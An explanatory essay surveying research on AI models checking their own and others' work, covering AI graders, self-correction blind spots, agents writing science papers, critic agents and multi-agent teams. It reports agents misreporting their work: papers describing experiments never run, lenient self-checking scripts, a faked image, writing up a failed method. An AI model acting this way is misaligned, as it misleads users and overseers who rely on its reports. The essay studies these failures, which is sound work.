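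GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, for example, came from an image generator and not from its 3D model. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, turn the object around and compare it with the picture. The Center for AI Safety argues that an AI judge shares the weaknesses of the AI workers it grades, and operating such software is one of them. This would also explain why the threshold stopped working, since newer models make work that looks finished, while older models' failures were often visible at a glance.

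OpenAI's automated grader for office tasks seems to come closer to human judgement. *GDPval* (2025) reports that it agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with one another on 71%. The experts took over an hour for each comparison, so a faster substitute would be valuable.

But a grader can be seriously biased even when the gap is only five points. Suppose experts prefer the AI's work in 40 of 100 comparisons and the grader disagrees with them in 34. The grader would report 40 wins for the AI if its disagreements were split evenly, but 74 if they all favoured the AI. Agreement would be 66% in both cases. On the Remote Labor Index, agreement is even less informative, because a grader that rejected everything would have agreed with people on 94% of GPT-5.5's projects.

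AI grading is more reliable when someone has already broken the question into facts to check. Brand and Burnham think AI grading is reasonable for APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law, where a model checks each answer against a list of self-contained facts.

### Noticing one's own mistakes

A model may miss an error in its own answer that it would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested this by presenting errors as either the model's own output or outside text, and called the difference a blind spot. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, which means roughly that it missed four in ten errors in its own output that it could have corrected in outside text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average blind spot of 64.5% for 14 open models that don't reason before they answer.

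Models seem to have the ability to correct their errors but not use it. When researchers inserted a word such as "But" or "However" after the mistake, the models corrected more of their errors. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that models rarely see people correct themselves in training text. This is plausible because writers usually publish the corrected version.

Mistakes have more time to become entrenched in long projects. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them linked to American national laboratories, to suggest 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine frontier agents then tried to carry out and write up each one. They had no time limit, and whenever an agent stopped, the harness restarted it, up to five times, so that it could review its own work.

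None of the agents' 135 papers met the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed a basic honesty check, even though the agents had the rules in advance. The text didn't match the code in 90 papers, the numbers didn't match the records in 85, and 68 papers described work the agent had never completed.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of model at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one size. It then used the same script to write a program that checked whether every experiment had finished. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, and the agent relied on that result in every later review, although four planned experiments had never started.

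Models also don't always fix the problems they notice. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its new method had missed its targets but still wrote the paper.

The newest models did better on the honesty check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents passed on none. However, Astra was also the judge, and it may have overlooked the same problems in its own papers that it overlooked while writing them. A scientist who regularly reported experiments that never took place would soon lose their job, but the size of the gap between models and people is unknown because nobody asked scientists to write the follow-ups under the same conditions.

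### When a second agent helps

If a model is more critical of other people's work than of its own, one remedy is to have a different agent review its work. The Center for AI Safety did this in its July tests because it found that agents were too optimistic about their own work. A separate critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the result with the brief, and the first agent revised the work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The researchers say this improved the results, but they don't report scores without the critic.

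A fresh critic doesn't share the assumptions built up while making the work. *Cross-Context Review* proposes achieving this separation by running the review in a new session. But a critic can't catch errors in material it can't inspect. GPT-5.5 produced its fake bathroom picture in a set-up that included a critic.

Adding more agents can also make checking worse. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model they tested, the share of sepsis patients that the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share that the single agent's program caught.

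The teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they had found it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for bystanders each assuming that someone else will help. Across five models, the single agents' programs caught 24 points more cases on average, and these three differences accounted for 84% of that lead.

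Part of the result was deliberate, because the agents also had a cost target that made it impossible to catch nearly every case. The link between skipped checks and worse results was weaker on a second task, a news recommender.

Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. Each reviewer's limited view of the program doesn't fully explain this, since some were told to consider the safety of the whole. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any file. Clear responsibility may also explain why a critic helps with freelance projects, where one agent handles the entire job and has to answer the criticism.

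### Checkability, tool skill and habit

How easily an answer can be checked explains much of this pattern. Models do well where a crash or a proof checker settles the question, fairly well on errors in papers, and badly where someone has to judge whether a client would be satisfied. The learning-signal view also predicts that recall on planted errors will keep rising quickly, because a program can insert errors into sound papers to create training examples in which the developer knows where the mistake is. Precision should improve more slowly, since an expert has to decide whether each unexpected flag is right.

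Training a model to imitate human reviewers is not enough to make it good at finding errors, at least for small models. Zubeldia and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on about 79,000 conference reviews, and it found fewer than 2% of the planted errors.

But models don't always use the checks available to them. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, access to Python and to the cited papers. Asked in one sentence to write a referee's report, it found 28.8% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and ran no calculations. With detailed instructions on what to check, it wrote 21 scripts and found 61.0%, but still never opened a cited paper. The researchers' own tool, which has to read the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while the next best system found 26.7%.

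The automated judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did, probably because it uses the software poorly. To test this, a person could open each project's files and take pictures of the 3D models from several sides for the judge to base its decisions on. If the judge still accepted nearly three times as many projects as people did, it would be struggling to know what a client wants rather than to use the software.

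Neither explanation covers the blind spot, where the error stays the same and only its apparent author changes. That looks more like a tendency to trust work already done, which developers can probably train away. In Lee and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 failed the honesty check on all 15 papers, while Claude Opus 5.5, a later model from the same company, passed it on four of them. This improvement is easier to trust than Astra's because Opus 5.5 was not judging its own work.
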